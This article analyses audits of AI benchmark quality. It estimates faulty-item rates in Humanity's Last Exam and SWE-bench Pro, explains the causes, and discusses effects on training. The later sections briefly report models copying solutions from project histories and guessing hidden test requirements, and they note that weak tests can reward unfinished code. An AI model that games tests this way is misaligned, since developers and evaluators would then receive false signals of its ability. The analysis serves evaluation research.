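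The choice of rule matters because reviewers make mistakes. If three reviewers each object to 4% of sound questions, about 12% of those questions will draw at least one objection. Discussion can fix these mistakes, but it can also persuade a lone expert to drop a correct objection. So the true error rate could be above or below 18%. Even 15.4% would mean about 385 faulty questions in the full set.

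The organizers also planned HLE-Rolling, a version that would keep changing after release. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) was a larger outside check, which re-examined all 2,500 questions for the Chinese company Alibaba. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and the explanation. Several language models also tried each question eight times, and Alibaba's own reviewers made the final decision. For questions that seemed fixable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections.

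The reviewers accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score, so the 1,143 shouldn't be read as a count of wrong answers.

The test results give a better estimate of the share of text-only questions that the reviewers changed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14.4% to 52.5% on those where they had changed the question or answer, and from 33.4% to 43.3% on all text-only questions. If a gain of 38 points on the changed questions produces a gain of 10 points overall, the changed questions must make up about 26% of the total. The other models' results imply between 24% and 29%.

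| Check | Questions | Share with a fault | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology | 29% | Published research contradicts the answer |
| HLE's organizers | All public questions | 15.4% | Experts disagree with the answer |
| HLE's organizers | Biology, chemistry and health | 18%, or 25% with one dissenter | Experts disagree with the answer |
| Zhai and colleagues | Text-only, all fields | about 26% (estimated from scores) | Reviewers changed the question or answer |

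The 26% includes questions whose worst fault is a garbled formula, but leaves out any errors among the 689 uncertain questions. It may also depend partly on the models that helped to identify suspect questions and suggest repairs, and some revised answers may have moved towards what models tend to answer, including their mistakes. Alibaba makes one of the model families in the comparison, though its Qwen3-Max gained no more than most of the others.

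The faults also occurred in fields where experts don't argue about the literature. Among the questions that reviewers didn't accept unchanged, 36.8% of those in mathematics had wrong answers, compared with 38.2% in biology and medicine.

Some of the corrections are debatable. One question was about speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. It asked how often the target accepts the draft's words when both are the same model. The original answer was slightly less than always, because the two steps use different calculations on the graphics chip and round numbers differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to always, which is right in theory. But an engineer who has watched real systems could defend the original answer, so the problem seems to be an unclear question more than a contributor's ignorance.

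### SWE-bench Pro

The program that grades an answer can also introduce faults. Scale's SWE-bench Pro tests models on software engineering, with 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The tasks come from changes that programmers made to real projects. The model gets a description of a new feature and must write code that passes tests of the feature without breaking anything that already worked. Scale describes the tasks as human-verified, with enough added context to make them solvable.

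In February 2026, OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). It withdrew the recommendation in July, after estimating from an audit that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks were broken.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains the method. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then ran the tests and inspected the code for each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found that 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%) were broken. Separately, five experienced software engineers examined each flagged task and formed their own view before using the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

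The faults fell into four groups:

- Overly strict tests demand details that the instructions never mention, so they reject working code. A test might look for a function under one particular name, for example.
- Underspecified instructions leave out something that the tests check and that a programmer couldn't reasonably guess.
- Misleading instructions point towards the wrong behaviour.
- Low-coverage tests check too little, so unfinished code passes.

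The first three faults make a good model look worse, while the last makes a weak one look better. The engineers and the agents differed most on low-coverage tests. This was the engineers' most common verdict for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

Models can pass some broken tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solves only the sound ones scores 70%, so at least ten points of the best score must come from broken tasks. Low-coverage tests could account for some of this. Models may also guess or remember what a hidden test requires. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

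OpenAI's estimate could be too low, because neither the agents nor the engineers examined the 445 tasks that the filter passed. It could be too high if the engineers, who had access to the filter's analysis, were more likely to fault tasks it had flagged. OpenAI sells coding models, so it benefits from an audit that blames faulty tasks for their failures. But the audit also led OpenAI to retract its own advice, and the engineers found more faults than its agents did.

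### How the errors arise

The cause of the strict tests is fairly well documented. Programmers write tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with the project's maintainers. When OpenAI inspected individual tasks, it found tests that enforced details missing from the instructions. The tests may have been good for their original purpose, but whoever prepared the tasks for models needed to add the missing details or loosen the tests, and in many cases did neither.

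For HLE, the conditions are documented, but their effect on the error rate is an inference. Selecting questions that models fail also selects wrong answers, just as it does in Mercor's projects. HLE's figures show how strong this effect could be. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got past the models. Suppose that 5% of the attempts, or 3,500, had a wrong official answer, and that the models never happened to give the same wrong answer. All 3,500 would get through and make up 27% of the questions that reached reviewers. (Contributors could revise a question and try again, so the attempts weren't all separate questions and this is only a rough guide.)

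Reviewers then had to find those mistakes quickly. Phan and colleagues write that reviewers didn't have to verify a full solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. The rule made the project manageable, because spending an hour on each of 13,000 questions would take one person more than six years of full-time work. But nobody can check a hard question in five minutes, so it seems very likely that errors got through, though no one has compared the questions reviewers solved in full with those they only skimmed.

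Contributors were also rewarded only if their questions were accepted. The organizers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper. A contributor who gave a wrong answer could still collect these rewards if no reviewer noticed. This may have encouraged people to submit doubtful questions, but the money and co-authorship also attracted qualified experts, who had a reason to be careful because contributors gave their names and institutions. None of the audits tested whether the rewards increased errors.

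### From faulty tests to training data

The HLE and SWE-bench Pro audits don't measure the error rate of the data Scale sells privately. That data could be better, because a paying customer can reject a poor batch, or worse, because outsiders can't inspect it and report mistakes. Much of Scale's commercial work comes from contractors, whereas HLE came from academics competing for prizes and SWE-bench Pro came from existing software. Quality may also vary between projects, since Scale recruited the science raters for HelpSteer3, whose labels trained a fairly good reward model.

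The same fault can also do different damage in training. A wrong answer key can teach a model the mistake, as Zhu and Kang found. An overly strict test does less harm if every attempt fails it, because algorithms like GRPO learn only from differences between the attempts' scores. But if a few attempts guess the hidden detail that the test checks for, training rewards the guess. A low-coverage test is worse for a developer who wants reliable code, because it can reward unfinished work every time. The training score will still rise, so it won't reveal the problem.
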